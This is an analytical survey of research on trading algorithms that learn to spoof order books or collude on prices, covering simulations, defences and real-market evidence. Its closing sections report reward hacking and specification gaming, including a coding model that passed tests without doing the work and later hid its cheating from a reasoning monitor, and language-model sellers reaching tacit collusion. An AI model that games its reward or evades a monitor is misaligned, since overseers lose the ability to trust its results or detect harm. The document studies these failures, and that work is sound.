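Liquidity, the ability to trade large quantities quickly and cheaply, depends on more than the spread. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied liquidity through a simulated market maker that posts eight buy orders and eight sell orders around its estimate of the asset's value. In the most liquid of nine markets, the orders started 8 ticks from that estimate and were 10 ticks apart. In the least liquid, they started 128 ticks away and were 100 ticks apart.

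Each market had twelve traders who read the order book and twelve who ignored it. The spoofer always placed a false bid for 200 units, one tick behind the best bid. A program trained by reinforcement learning chose only the price of the spoofer's real sell order, so the experiment measures how profitable spoofing is, not whether a program would discover it. Gu and colleagues also tested a spoofer with a fixed sell price and one whose sell price they had tuned for each market.

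Spoofing made money in all nine markets, but it was much less profitable in the liquid ones, where the trained and tuned spoofers also did much less damage to traders who read the order book. The tuned spoofer did best by selling 10 ticks above the asset's estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 ticks above it in the least liquid one.

Gu and colleagues give two reasons. First, order-book traders treat the market maker's cheap sell orders as evidence that low bids can succeed, which partly offsets the effect of the false bid. Second, those orders compete with the spoofer's own sale, because if false demand does push up the price, buyers take the market maker's cheaper shares first.

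Unlike a real market maker, the one in this simulation follows a fixed rule and cannot withdraw if quoting stops being worthwhile. The learning market makers described above chose spreads so wide that informed traders had nothing to gain. Liquidity can therefore protect a market from spoofing only if something makes the market makers compete.

### Traders who stop believing the book

Traders can also protect themselves by relying less on the order book, but they then lose some of the information it provides. Wang and colleagues measured this shift by comparing equilibria with and without a spoofer. In one market with 65 traders and moderate changes in the asset's value, 57 per cent relied on the book when there was no spoofer. With a spoofer, 41 per cent did so in one equilibrium and 50 per cent in another.

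When the asset's value changed more sharply, reliance on the order book fell from 37 per cent to either 29 per cent or zero. The traders' combined gains fell by 1.5 per cent in the first case and 7 per cent in the second. Spoofing is pointless if no trader uses the book, but everyone then trades with less information.

A more selective defence worked better. Wang and colleagues let traders ignore the second-best price on each side, because the simulated spoofer places its false order just behind the best bid. In a market without spoofing, this left the traders' average gain unchanged at 655 points, while ignoring the best price reduced it to 645. When a spoofer was present, ignoring the second-best price brought price distortion close to zero.

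The spoofer can respond by moving its order, but it then earns less. In the same market, it earned 295 by trading honestly and 356 by spoofing just behind the best bid. Placing the false order behind the second-best bid earned it only 312, even against traders who still read the whole book. Moving one level back removed nearly three-quarters of the gain from spoofing. Wang and colleagues did not test layering, which could still fool a trader who ignores one level.

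They also had the exchange hide the best prices from everybody. In the order book from the opening example, hiding one level would leave 100.99 as the highest visible bid and 101.04 as the lowest visible offer. A spoofer would have to place a false bid at a lower price for it to be seen, and could no longer tell how many genuine bids were ahead of it.

Hiding one or two levels of the order book raised the traders' total gains in two of the three markets tested. It made spoofing less common under most settings and eliminated it under some. In the third market, where the asset's value changed sharply, traders lost more from the missing information than they had from spoofing. Hiding four levels could drastically reduce the number of traders who used the book.

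A spoofer can uncover hidden bids by submitting small orders at slightly higher prices. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effort and risk of this probing generally outweigh the gain. But in their results, probing did raise the spoofer's profit when it could make enough attempts, usually between 2 and 19 at each time step. That much activity would be conspicuous, but a fast program could manage it with little difficulty. They wrote the probing rules by hand, so it remains unknown whether a learning program would find an easier way around the hidden prices.

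### Batch auctions, delays and cancellation fees

Three other proposals would change how every order reaches or leaves the book. Most of the evidence on them concerns honest trading, because Byrd, Gu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all simulated continuous markets without uniform delays.

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects sealed orders over a short interval and then executes all the trades at a single price. If the exchange reveals nothing about the orders before the auction, a trader who cancels a false order in time misleads nobody. Aldridge (2026) explains in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that the drawback is delay, because no new transaction price can appear between auctions. When Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020, liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized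 companies. In Aldridge's own simulation of traders who dislike waiting, total welfare was 52 per cent higher on a continuous exchange with a visible book than under batch auctions. That comparison leaves out any harm from manipulation, which a batch auction would have to reduce by enough to make up for the lost welfare.

A speed bump delays orders on their way to the exchange. The American exchange IEX, for example, holds each incoming order for 350 microseconds. If every trader faced that delay, Byrd's spoofing learner would keep its full speed advantage, but its false bids would be exposed for longer to sell orders already on their way.

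Slowing only the spoofer would do more. Gu and colleagues compared a spoofer that could revise its orders about every 50 time steps with one that had to wait about 167. The slower spoofer earned 26 per cent less in the most liquid market and 11 per cent less in the least liquid. But an exchange would have to identify the spoofer before it could impose the delay.

Every spoofer cancels orders, so a fee on cancelled orders would make spoofing less profitable. In the opening example, the manipulator cancels 400 shares in total to gain 24 cents, so a fee of 0.06 cents per cancelled share would remove the profit. Honest traders would also pay the fee. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95 per cent of limit orders on Nasdaq. A market maker that cancelled at that rate, with orders of equal size, would cancel 19 shares for each one it traded and pay 1.14 cents in fees. In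 the example's order book, it would earn only one cent, half the spread, on each share it traded.

A fee per order would be even less precise, since canceling a false bid for 200 shares would cost the same as canceling an honest bid for one. Byrd's learner paid a small charge for every request it sent to the exchange, including cancellations, and still learned to spoof. Critics also argue that cancellation fees would drive away the traders who supply liquidity and slow the market's recovery after a crash.

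### Who pays

Most of these remedies work without identifying a manipulator, but some still require particular knowledge.

| Change | Who bears most of the cost | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from untried prices | Firms that profit from high prices | How each firm's program learns |
| Narrower spreads or more liquidity | Market makers, or whoever pays them to quote | Nothing about individual traders |
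| Ignoring one price level | Almost nobody, if it is the right level | Where false orders usually sit |
| Hiding the best prices | Traders who use the book | How quickly the asset's value changes |
| Batch auctions | Traders who need to trade at once | How long a delay the market can bear |
| Cancellation fees | Market makers, and their customers through wider spreads | Nothing about individual traders |

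The remedies can also work against each other. If a cancellation fee leads market makers to widen their spreads, Cartea and colleagues' market maker would spoof over a wider range of inventory aversion. Hiding the best prices makes spoofing harder, but Guarino and colleagues' market makers needed information about other quotes to reach competitive prices. By contrast, Dou and colleagues' speculators stopped colluding at low noise when they could no longer see the previous price. An exchange that hides information to prevent either spoofing or collusion would therefore need to know how the programs in its market learn before it could predict the effect on the other.

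## Evidence from real markets

Real order data can show whether the incentive to spoof exists outside a simulator. They show much less about whether algorithms learn to spoof from reward, because the known spoofers are people or programs that people wrote to spoof.

### Spoofing by people

Because public order data are anonymous, the best studies rely on private records. Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, used a record of every order and trade on the Korea Exchange that identified individual accounts. They found that investors placed orders that had little chance of trading but made the order book look heavily unbalanced under the exchange's disclosure rule at the time. About half of these orders accompanied day trading. The spoofers made "substantial extra profits" and tended to target small, volatile companies with low share prices and less transparent management.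 Spoofing fell drastically after the exchange changed its disclosure rule, which supports the finding from simulations that the information shown in an order book affects how much spoofing occurs.

Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, counted suspicious orders in 127 Canadian stocks between May 2010 and July 2011. Their data carried a masked code for each trader. They classed a buy order as attempted spoofing if the trader

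- entered it above the best bid, within a second of placing a smaller sell order,
- bought nothing during that second, and
- cancelled it within a second after the sell order traded or the trader withdrew it.

The same rules applied in reverse to false sell orders. On an average day, an average stock had 128 such orders, and the trader's genuine order traded in only 5 cases. This 4 per cent success rate could mean that spoofing usually fails, or that many of the 128 orders were honest ones that the trader quickly reconsidered. Brogaard and colleagues made their rules strict to exclude market makers, so they expect to have missed some spoofing.

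Spoofing also responded to the threat of punishment. In the five days after the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced legal action over market manipulation, spoofing fell in Canadian stocks that also traded in the United States, relative to those that did not. The traders responsible presumably knew about the legal action. A program trained only on its own profits would not receive this news, so such announcements would affect it only if its owners intervened.

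Brogaard and colleagues use these drops to estimate the harm from spoofing, and find that it makes prices more volatile, raises trading costs and slows price discovery. The estimate assumes that the announcements affected markets only through spoofing. But the announcements concerned manipulation in general, so other kinds may have declined at the same time.

### How spoofable is a real order book?

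Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, asked which orders on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase could have served as profitable false orders. They trained a small neural network to predict how the price would move in the second after each new order. Its inputs were the spread and the recent flow of orders, including their sizes and distances from the best price.

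They then imagined a trader with $100 of Bitcoin to sell, who posts it at the best ask and sells at the market price if it has not traded within a second. For each real bid, they compared two expected costs:

$$\Delta C = E[\text{cost without the bid}] - E[\text{cost with the bid}]$$

The second cost includes the risk that the bid is filled and the spoofer has to sell the unwanted Bitcoin at a loss. If ΔC is positive, the bid would have been worth posting as a false order, and the method flags it. The method applies the same test to sell orders, with buying and selling reversed.

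The method flagged 7 per cent of 88.3 million orders over four days, and 31 per cent of those worth at least $4,500. The paper dates the training data to December 2022 and the tested orders to December 2024, but one of the years may be a mistake. The table compares flagged and unflagged large orders. A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent.

| Large orders | Average size | Distance from best price | Price move in the next second |
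|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | $25,291 | 7.45 basis points | 0.15 basis points |
| Not flagged | $15,980 | 4.06 basis points | 0.05 basis points |

The 31 per cent figure measures the opportunity for spoofing, not how much took place. It amounts to about 2.7 million large orders in four days, and many of their owners must have wanted to trade. The figure also depends on the assumed $100 sale. Selling through a waiting order instead of at the market price saves a fee of 5 basis points, or 5 cents on $100. If a false bid raises the chance of selling this way by ten percentage points, the spoofer gains about half a cent on average. If a false bid of average size trades, the spoofer pays a $12.65 fee to sell the Bitcoin again, before any loss on the price. Spoofing is then profitable only if the false bid trades less than about once in 2,500 attempts. For a $1,000 sale, the limit would be about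 once in 250, and more orders would qualify.

This arithmetic also weakens the evidence for one of the paper's main conclusions, that spoofers rarely post at the best price. Fabre and Challet found practically no flagged large orders there, but an order at the best price often trades, so the method would seldom flag it even if a spoofer had placed it. The same problem weakens their argument against models such as the one by Cartea and colleagues, in which the false order sits at the best price. The Canadian study has the opposite bias, because its definition counts only orders that improve on the best price. Stronger evidence that spoofers place false orders deep in the book comes from Korea, where the accounts were visible and the orders had little chance of trading.

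The examples that Fabre and Challet examined more closely look more like deliberate spoofing. Flagged orders often arrived in bursts, with similar round-number sizes and at several prices at once, as in layering. Trades on the other side followed. But market makers also post at several prices, and without trader identities nobody can confirm that one person placed all the orders in a burst or had a genuine order waiting on the other side.

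Large Bitcoin orders also had a clearer effect on the predicted price of Ether, another cryptocurrency, than Ether orders had on that of Bitcoin. A spoofer could therefore post false orders in one market and profit in another. None of the learning traders in the simulated spoofing experiments could do this.

### The algorithms that firms use

The best public account of learning algorithms in real trading is *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023), by the Dutch regulator, the AFM. In 2022 the AFM surveyed and interviewed a sample of high-frequency firms that trade with their own money, mostly as market makers or by exploiting price differences between markets. At these firms, 80 to 100 per cent of the algorithms trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component.

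Almost all of these components used supervised learning, meaning they learned to predict prices from past examples. People wrote the rules that turned a prediction into an order or a cancellation. The AFM found no reinforcement learning in use, though most firms thought it might become a promising technique.

The models relied mainly on the order book, including the balance between buy and sell orders, often through hundreds or thousands of inputs. The survey thus found many algorithms that spoofing could mislead, as it misled the order-book traders in Byrd's simulation, but no program of the kind that had learned to spoof.

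The AFM considers it likely that a reinforcement learner would manipulate the market if it profited from exploiting weaknesses in other algorithms. That judgement is based partly on simulation research and discussions with academics, so it adds little independent evidence. In October 2024, Bloomberg's *Dutch Regulator Works to Develop Better Algorithm Controls* reported that the AFM was studying the risk with the University of Oxford.

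Newer publications show growing concern but do not repeat the question about reinforcement learning. According to the AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026), 72 per cent of the proprietary traders that responded used AI or planned to within a year. That figure covers AI in general and does not separate out firms that let a program choose its own orders. In April 2026 the AFM warned that self-learning systems may produce patterns that resemble coordination between firms that have never been in contact, but it did not identify a case. TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026) reported that the regulator was also tightening its supervision of algorithmic trading.

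No public enforcement case appears to attribute manipulation to a strategy that an algorithm learned on its own. People have instead instructed programs to spoof. Michael Coscia, a futures trader whose prosecution Brogaard and colleagues used to help define spoofing, had a programmer write his software. Byrd notes that the CFTC resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a record $920 million settlement.

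The absence of a case is weak evidence that learned manipulation has not happened. If American law does not treat unintended spoofing as an offence, prosecutors have little reason to bring such a case. A simpler explanation, at least up to 2022, is that few firms were using programs that could have learned to manipulate, as the Dutch survey suggests.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The closest field evidence on self-learning algorithms concerns tacit collusion in a very different market, retail petrol. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studies German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Algorithmic pricing software became widely available there by mid-2017.

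The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from behaviour. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

Stations that adopt may differ from those that do not, for example because they expect their margins to rise. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt from adoption across its brand, which depends largely on decisions at headquarters. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 9 per cent on average, with no increase at stations that had no local competitor. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by about 28 per cent if both did.

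Better demand forecasts should also help a station with no competitors, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Margins also took about a year to rise, which would fit algorithms gradually learning not to undercut each other.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers inferred when stations adopted the software, and random labelling errors make an effect look larger with this statistical method. If they had mislabelled one in ten adopters and one in ten non-adopters, a true increase of about 7 per cent would appear as 9. The study shows that margins rose when competitors automated their pricing, but not how the programs produced the increase. The researchers could not see the software's rules or force a station to cut its price and watch its rival, as Tran and Yu did with their simulated sellers. The algorithms may have learned to punish price cuts,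 failed to learn that undercutting was profitable, or followed a price-matching rule that somebody wrote.

### From the simulator to the exchange

Some differences between simulated and real markets make learned manipulation less likely, while others only make it harder to detect.

**Other traders adapt.** Byrd's order-book traders kept losing money without changing their behaviour, but the Dutch firms regularly update the weights in their models. If false orders made the order book a worse guide to prices, those updates should reduce its influence. Real traders are also more capable than simulated ones. The simple background traders that Byrd later ran alongside recorded Nasdaq orders lost money on average, including those that read the order book. Aldridge cites evidence from the London Stock Exchange that races between fast traders are frequent and last microseconds, so a learner could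 not count on the huge speed advantage it had in Byrd's 2022 simulation.

All this makes learned spoofing less profitable and therefore less likely, but not impossible, since people have profited from spoofing real traders. The AFM also points out that a model with hundreds of interacting inputs may be misled for longer before anyone notices.

**Exploring in a live market costs real money because any random order might trade.** In a simulator, a learner can post thousands of them for free. In the Coinbase example, the learner would have to detect a gain of half a cent among occasional losses of more than $12, and one early loss could make it avoid false orders for a long time. A program is therefore unlikely to learn spoofing from scratch in a live market. A firm would sensibly train the program in a simulator first, so the risk of it learning to spoof moves there. The firm can at least inspect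 every order in its own simulator, though it may not do so.

Many commercial platforms test a trading strategy by replaying old orders, which do not change in response to the strategy's trades. A program trained this way is therefore less likely to learn manipulation, as in Mizuta's control experiment. But replay is also a poor safety test, because if a program has learned to spoof elsewhere, replay will show its false orders but not their effect on other traders.

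**Firms check orders before sending them.** The AFM expects algorithmic trading firms to have controls against market manipulation and review them every year, and it expects senior management to sign off on the review. It is also working with other European regulators on pre-trade controls to stop erroneous orders from disrupting the market, according to Bloomberg. A limit on order size would block the largest false bids and make crude spoofing less likely, but it would not stop a sequence of modest orders. If blocked orders earn nothing, a learning algorithm may settle on manipulation that passes the checks, which would be harder to detect.

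Market data are anonymous, which makes manipulation harder to see. Anonymity might even encourage manipulation, because traders who cannot identify a spoofer cannot learn to ignore that trader's orders. It also makes detectors harder to train. *Detecting Spoofing in High Frequency Trading Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2024) points out that supervised learning needs labelled examples. Nobody can reliably label an order as spoofing without knowing what else the same trader did.

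Regulators can obtain traders' identities, which researchers lack, but they cannot tell from an account number whether a person wrote the strategy or a program learned it. To find out, investigators would need the program's reward and training records, which the firm holds. The AFM expects firms to be able to explain why their algorithms sent particular orders. The firms in its 2023 study were not very concerned about being able to do so, and argued that regulators should judge an algorithm by its orders and trades, regardless of how it arrived at them.

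## What the experiments show about specification gaming

No public case shows a program learning from its reward to manipulate a real exchange, so any general lesson about specification gaming has to come from the simulations. They support an argument with four premises:

1. The program can carry out a forbidden strategy using only permitted actions.
2. That strategy makes more profit than any honest one.
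3. The reward counts profit and leaves out the prohibition.
4. Training searches well enough to find the most profitable strategy.

If all four are true, the trained program will use the forbidden strategy. The argument works equally well for scores other than profit.

Byrd gives the clearest evidence that a learner can arrive at a prohibited strategy using only permitted actions. His learner spoofed with six ordinary actions, while a version that could not post or cancel low bids did not spoof. The traders in the simulations by Mizuta and by Tsaknaki and colleagues needed only to buy and sell.

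It is harder to show that manipulation beats every honest strategy. An exact model makes it possible to check them all, and Cartea and colleagues found in theirs that spoofing was the best strategy across a range of conditions. Byrd compared his learner with only a few simple honest traders, so a better honest strategy may exist. Manipulation also isn't profitable in every market, because false bids earn nothing if nobody reads the order book.

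Neither Byrd nor Tsaknaki and colleagues included a penalty for manipulation in the reward. When researchers added a large enough fine to the grid model of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, honest trading became the best strategy, which is consistent with the argument. The manipulators trained by Shearer and Rauterberg fit the argument less well, because they were rewarded for moving the benchmark.

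The premise that a program's search will find the prohibited strategy is the least secure. Cartea and colleagues assume it. Byrd's learner found spoofing within ten simulated days, but Warlick's deep Q-network often learned to profit without spoofing. A program that settles on a good honest strategy may never reach the prohibited one, so manipulation becomes more likely as search improves but is not certain.

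### When two rewards disagree

The reward a program trains on is usually a stand-in, or proxy, for what its designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe how the two can come apart. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the proxy reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

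$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from π to π′ improves the score and makes the real outcome worse.

Leaving something out of the reward does not always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a reward that counts only two of the rooms is safe. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Omissions are harmless as long as everything omitted, combined, matters less than each thing the reward includes.

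In Byrd's market, the part of the true reward that the proxy omits is much larger than the part it includes. Suppose the proxy is the trader's own profit, and the true reward is that profit minus the combined losses of the ten order-book traders. Byrd's daily averages then give these results in dollars.

| Trader | Own profit | Order-book traders' losses | Profit minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, honest | 517 | 12,901 | −12,384 |
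| Unguided learner, 1,500-share bids | 120,997 | 5,021,285 | −4,900,288 |
| Learner with reward shaping | 19,987 | 786,052 | −766,065 |

The ranking reverses even if the designer cares very little about other traders. If each dollar they lose counts as *w* dollars, honest trading is better than unguided spoofing when

$$517 - 12{,}901\,w > 120{,}997 - 5{,}021{,}285\,w, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w > 0.024$$

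So the designer only has to value a dollar of their losses at two and a half cents.

This result depends on whose losses the true reward subtracts. In a market where traders only pass money to one another, everyone else's combined loss equals the learner's profit, so subtracting that total would make the true reward zero for every strategy. A constant reward never ranks strategies in the opposite order to a proxy, but only because it doesn't rank them at all. Subtracting all losses would also penalise an honest trader who profits from better information. A realistic true reward would have to subtract only the losses caused by misleading orders, which requires someone to identify those orders.

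*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than some ordinary base policy. If the base policy is Byrd's fixed honest trader, the learner with reward shaping is also reward hacking once *w* exceeds about 0.025. This test doesn't require a spoofing detector, but it shares the weakness of counting losses from honest bids.

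### Why a safe proxy is so rare

Skalse and colleagues prove that, when a program can randomise, a proxy reward almost always conflicts with the true reward on some of the policies available to it. The only exceptions are when one of the two rewards is constant or when both rank every policy identically.

A small invented example shows why.

| Program | Profit | Harm | Profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
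| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 60 | 5 | 55 |
| Bold | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Bold on 80% of days, otherwise idle | 80 | 32 | 48 |

The first three programs rank in the same order by profit as by profit minus harm. The fourth program, a mixture of two of them, ranks above the cautious program on profit but below it on profit minus harm. A mixture like this is possible whenever the relative gaps between the programs' scores differ between the two rewards.

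A safe proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking always exists if the choice is limited to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, or else avoid optimising a reward. Byrd's restricted learner takes the first approach. The theorem still applies to it because it could randomise, but without false bids the remaining conflicts did far less damage.

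Under the theorem, a conflict exists somewhere among the policies, but training may not find it, and it may be small. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The trading experiments add similar evidence about which conflicts a learner reaches.

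### Two failures that call for different remedies

A spoofing learner is good at its task and has found a profitable way to exploit a gap in its objective. Dou and colleagues' over-pruned speculators, by contrast, perform poorly because they gave up profitable orders after unlucky losses. Their profits are high only because their rivals make the same mistake.

Goldstein describes Q-learners that can also plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, they bought until the price overshot, then sold to traders who were following the trend. Basic Q-learners, which only react to past results, did not do this. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) explains why such a scheme is hard to sustain. Once the price is far too high, each speculator is tempted to abandon the plan. If the bubble never forms, the others can do little to punish whoever held back. The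 planning Q-learners overcame both obstacles without communicating.

The change can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A trading program could likewise learn to buy cheaply first and discover false bids only later, so a firm that tested it halfway through training would see only honest trading.

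Flawed learning differs because a better learner can detect its mistake. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the mistake in one group of pricing studies is to treat profits as random draws from a fixed distribution, when they depend on rivals that are also learning. In Asker and colleagues' experiment, having programs learn from prices they had not tried corrected this mistake. Random exploration can also help. In the model of *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), programs that keep randomising do not learn to collude in the long run, whereas identical programs that never randomise always end up with seemingly collusive prices, presumably because they always choose the same price as each other and never observe what undercutting would earn.

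Dou and colleagues think firms are unlikely to adopt the better learner, because one firm's upgrade would force the others to follow until hardly anyone made a profit. That is a reason for the firms as a group to hold back, but *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) finds that a single seller gains by exploring more than its rival, since it can undercut more often while the rival keeps cooperating. Each seller therefore has a reason to explore more, which hampers collusion. The two papers study different settings of the algorithm, so both could be right about their own markets.

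Collusion sustained by punishment belongs in the same category as spoofing, because no seller can gain by abandoning it alone. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced Q-learning with a modern neural-network method that applies what it learns about one price to similar prices. The sellers could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. In 36 per cent of simulations, they had also learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

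Frick's other simulations are harder to classify. Where prices were high without effective punishment, the best available price cut typically raised profit by only hundredths of a per cent. These sellers had failed to find the best reply, but they had so little to gain from it that more training might not make them compete. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) raises the same problem for Q-learning sellers by testing whether their apparent punishments deter anyone. It pairs sellers from separate training runs and switches learning off, so each meets a rival it has never trained against.

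### Simulator bugs

Some well-known cases of specification gaming exploit an error in the simulator. Skalse and colleagues mention a running robot that learned to cartwheel so successfully that it broke the simulation. Such a strategy is useless outside the simulator, and correcting the physics removes it. Spoofing, however, depends on traders reading the order book, as real traders do. A more accurate simulator would not necessarily remove it, and a program might even learn to spoof better in one.

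Some trading results are less clear-cut. Most of the extra profit in Byrd's social media experiment must have come from replayed orders that could not react to anything, which is a defect of the simulator. The round trips that Tsaknaki and colleagues found depend on a price formula in which an order's effect on price grows more slowly than its size. Research on individual trades supports that general shape, but the formula could still be wrong about a long sequence of trades. If real prices gradually fell back after each purchase, much of the profit might disappear.

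### Three objections

Critics can fairly say that the designers built a profitable weakness into these markets. Real markets have the same weakness, at least for spoofing, since people have made money from spoofing in Korea.

Language models that shop on people's behalf tend to favour products near the top of a list. In one test cited in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half 77 per cent of the time. Affonso built measured biases of this size into a simulated shopping agent and used Q-learning to train a platform and six sellers. The platform could rank products by quality or by what sellers paid, and sellers could choose how heavily to manipulate their descriptions. Consumers' gains, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37 per cent. The harm persisted under eight learning algorithms and disappeared only when Affonso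 removed the biases.

The results in this market also depended heavily on the surrounding rules. With the same learning method and the same options for sellers, consumers gained 10 per cent when the platform ranked by quality and only the sellers learned, because the better sellers could afford more persuasion. However, manipulation was a ready-made option with four levels of intensity, and the shopping agent was a fixed formula.

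Goldstein suggests that experiments on programs carry over to real markets more easily than experiments on people, because a program has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That may be true of the learning program, but it does not make the simulated traders in the experiment more realistic.

A small list of actions also makes discovery easy. With six actions, random choice produces the sequence "buy, bid, wait, sell" about once in 1,300 attempts, so Byrd's learner was almost certain to try it. That is a good reason not to treat his result as evidence of ingenuity, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk, because the sequence still had to earn more reward than the others. Tsaknaki and colleagues' learner could buy or sell up to 15 units at each step, and it still found a profitable round trip. However, the rules forced its last trade, and no experiment has yet shown a program assembling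 a spoof while choosing every price and size itself.

Specification gaming does not require intent, and traders in the order book lose the same money whatever the program intended. This holds even if the third objection, that a program without intent cannot spoof, is correct, as it may well be under American law. Byrd remarks that a program could plausibly spoof by accident, whereas a human hardly could.

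### Language models

Language models can already have a strategy when an experiment starts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language models acting as rival sellers gave weight to future profits and reached sustained collusion after an average of 195 rounds. Frick's sellers needed tens of thousands of periods, so trial and error can't explain much of the language models' collusion. The models more likely drew on their pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and on the instructions in their prompts.

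A language model and a Q-learner behaved differently when paired. The Q-learner had already trained against another Q-learner until its prices settled. The language model tried to establish cooperative pricing, but the Q-learner did not respond, and prices drifted down towards the competitive level. A firm might therefore change a language model's conduct by rewriting its prompt, but doing so would have no effect on a Q-learner.

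To show that a language model learned its behaviour from reward, researchers have to keep the model fixed and vary the training. Tran and Yu did this with their pricing model, which learned either to ignore price cuts or to match them, depending on the rival it trained against. In one experiment, Nandi and colleagues gave Claude models ordinary trading tasks without training them on trading profit. The models triggered no spoofing alerts, but this is weak evidence of what they would do after such training.

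Programming tasks are a closer parallel to Byrd's learner. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained an OpenAI model with a reward for passing software tests. It learned to pass some of them without doing the work, for instance by ending the program with a success signal before all the tests had run. All four premises of the argument apply. Pretraining probably also made the search easier, because a model that has already learned how test software works does not have to find the trick by chance.

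Baker and colleagues had a second language model read the first one's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat. When they rewarded the first model for avoiding these flags and trained it for long enough, it still cheated often but stopped revealing its plans in its reasoning. Byrd's results look broadly similar, since his guided learners scored low on the detector while the order-book traders still lost heavily. The coding result is stronger evidence because Baker and colleagues could check for cheating without the monitor they had trained against, whereas Byrd had no independent measure of spoofing.
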